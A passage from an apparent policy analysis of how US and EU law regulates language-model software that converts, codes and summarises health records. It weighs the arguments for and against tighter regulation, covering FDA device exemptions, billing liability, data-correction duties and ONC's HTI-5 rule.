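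| EU device law | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device if intended for billing | Class IIa or higher if it informs treatment |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk if Class IIa or above |
| European Health Data Space | Covered if used in patient care | Covered if used in patient care | Outside if used only for billing | Covered if part of the record system |

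Almost every regime regulates the summariser most heavily, although its output is the most likely to be read by a doctor before it does any harm. The billing coder is regulated least, but at most hospitals a person reviews its suggestions. The mapper and normaliser are regulated only slightly more than the billing coder, and usually nobody checks their work. Device law developed this way because regulators wanted to control software that influences clinicians' decisions, and they treated moving data as a lower-level, mechanical step.

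The table also shows that whether device law covers a product depends heavily on how the vendor describes it. A vendor could market the same model as a billing coder or as a tool for keeping the problem list complete. The model would produce the same codes and errors either way, but only the billing description clearly keeps it outside device law.

### Laws that apply to the wrong entry

Software outside device law can still produce entries that expose a hospital to legal penalties. In the US, the False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly bills the government for something false. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest coding mistakes. A hospital that sent out "touchless" codes for years without auditing any, after warnings that they were inflated, would have a much weaker defence. Errors by coding software may therefore carry the largest legal penalties,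 even though it is the least regulated of these products as software.

Under the US health privacy rules (HIPAA), patients can ask a provider to amend a wrong record. If the provider agrees, it must make reasonable efforts to tell others who hold the information and might rely on it to the patient's harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart go further, requiring organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and to pass a correction on to every recipient unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

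This duty is meant to ensure that corrections reach the copies, but the hospital needs a log of where each entry went, and usually a patient has to notice the mistake first. The duty to correct also falls on the hospital as the holder of the data, so a vendor that learns of a fault in its model may have no duty under these laws to tell the affected patients.

### The case for more regulation

The best argument for tighter rules comes from the FDA's reasoning in 2011. The agency warned that a data system that converts information inaccurately or incompletely can lead to wrong diagnosis or treatment. It nevertheless chose the lightest class of regulation because these systems had no "new or unique algorithms" and their manufacturers would still have to follow quality rules, analyse risks and report adverse events.

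Neither reason holds for a language model that converts records, because the algorithm is new and can fail in ways that a fixed table can't. Since 2016, exempt software has also been free of the quality and reporting duties. A hospital that buys a model-based converter for device data today can have less regulatory protection than one that bought a simple fixed converter in 2012.

Nonalgorithmic makes a separate argument for disclosure. It accepts that few clinicians read the source attributes at the bedside, but argues that the real readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor the software. A large majority of public commenters opposed removing the attributes. Without the rule, each hospital has to negotiate for the same facts in its own contract, which is easier for a big hospital group than for a rural clinic. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*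 (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector has already asked the government for help evaluating AI tools.

Nonalgorithmic also points to a case where official checking produced useful numbers. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. These figures are public only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release. Approving treatments is a different task from converting records, so the figures don't measure how accurate a mapper is. But the case does show that an error rate will usually stay unknown if nobody has to record it.

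### The case against burdening the plumbing

Most record conversion is routine, and a hospital may run hundreds of interfaces. If each one needed device documentation, and each change of vocabulary or prompt needed a new assessment, hospitals would update them less often and keep retired codes for longer. In 2011, the FDA rejected a suggestion to impose special controls on data systems, partly because the systems and their communication protocols changed too often for such controls to work well; language models change even faster.

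If regulation keeps hospitals from using a model, what they do instead may also be worse than using an unregulated one. Manual mapping is slow and error-prone, and hospitals that can't afford it leave data unconverted. An allergy missing from the next hospital's records is equally dangerous whether a compliance backlog held it up or a model dropped it.

ONC argues that the disclosure duties cost money, discouraged investment and produced disclosures that clinicians rarely opened. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, agrees with the direction and welcomed several of the changes, though it was still studying the details. In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also predicts that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market. It wants to leave room for combining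 FHIR with newer standards that connect language models to other software, so its plans include record conversion by models.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. The $1.55 billion covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show what the AI disclosures cost. Clinicians ignored the attributes, but that is little evidence about their value to buyers, who need them before signing and again when the model changes. The FDA also relied in 2011 on the absence of reported harm from data systems, but people wouldn't trace silent conversion errors to the software.

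The argument about cost is stronger against full device approval, particularly for a mapper whose proposals people review before use. Disclosure also has limits. The hospital in Taitung could not have learned from a label listing the training data and validation results that a model built in Kaohsiung would lose so much accuracy there, and would have had to test the model on its own records to find out.

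The two sides are closer than the debate suggests if regulators distinguish models that propose rules from models that write entries. Regulators could leave the first group alone and require of the second roughly what the FDA required in 2011: registration, a quality system and reports of harmful failures, without approval before sale. Vendors would still complain about the paperwork, and someone would have to decide what counts as human review, but the requirements would apply to the products whose errors are hardest to see.

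In the US, imposing general duties of this kind would probably take an act of Congress, because the exemptions are in the statute. The FDA can bring an exempt function back under device law only if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. The evidence for such a finding would come mostly from incident reports, which device law does not require vendors of exempt software to file.
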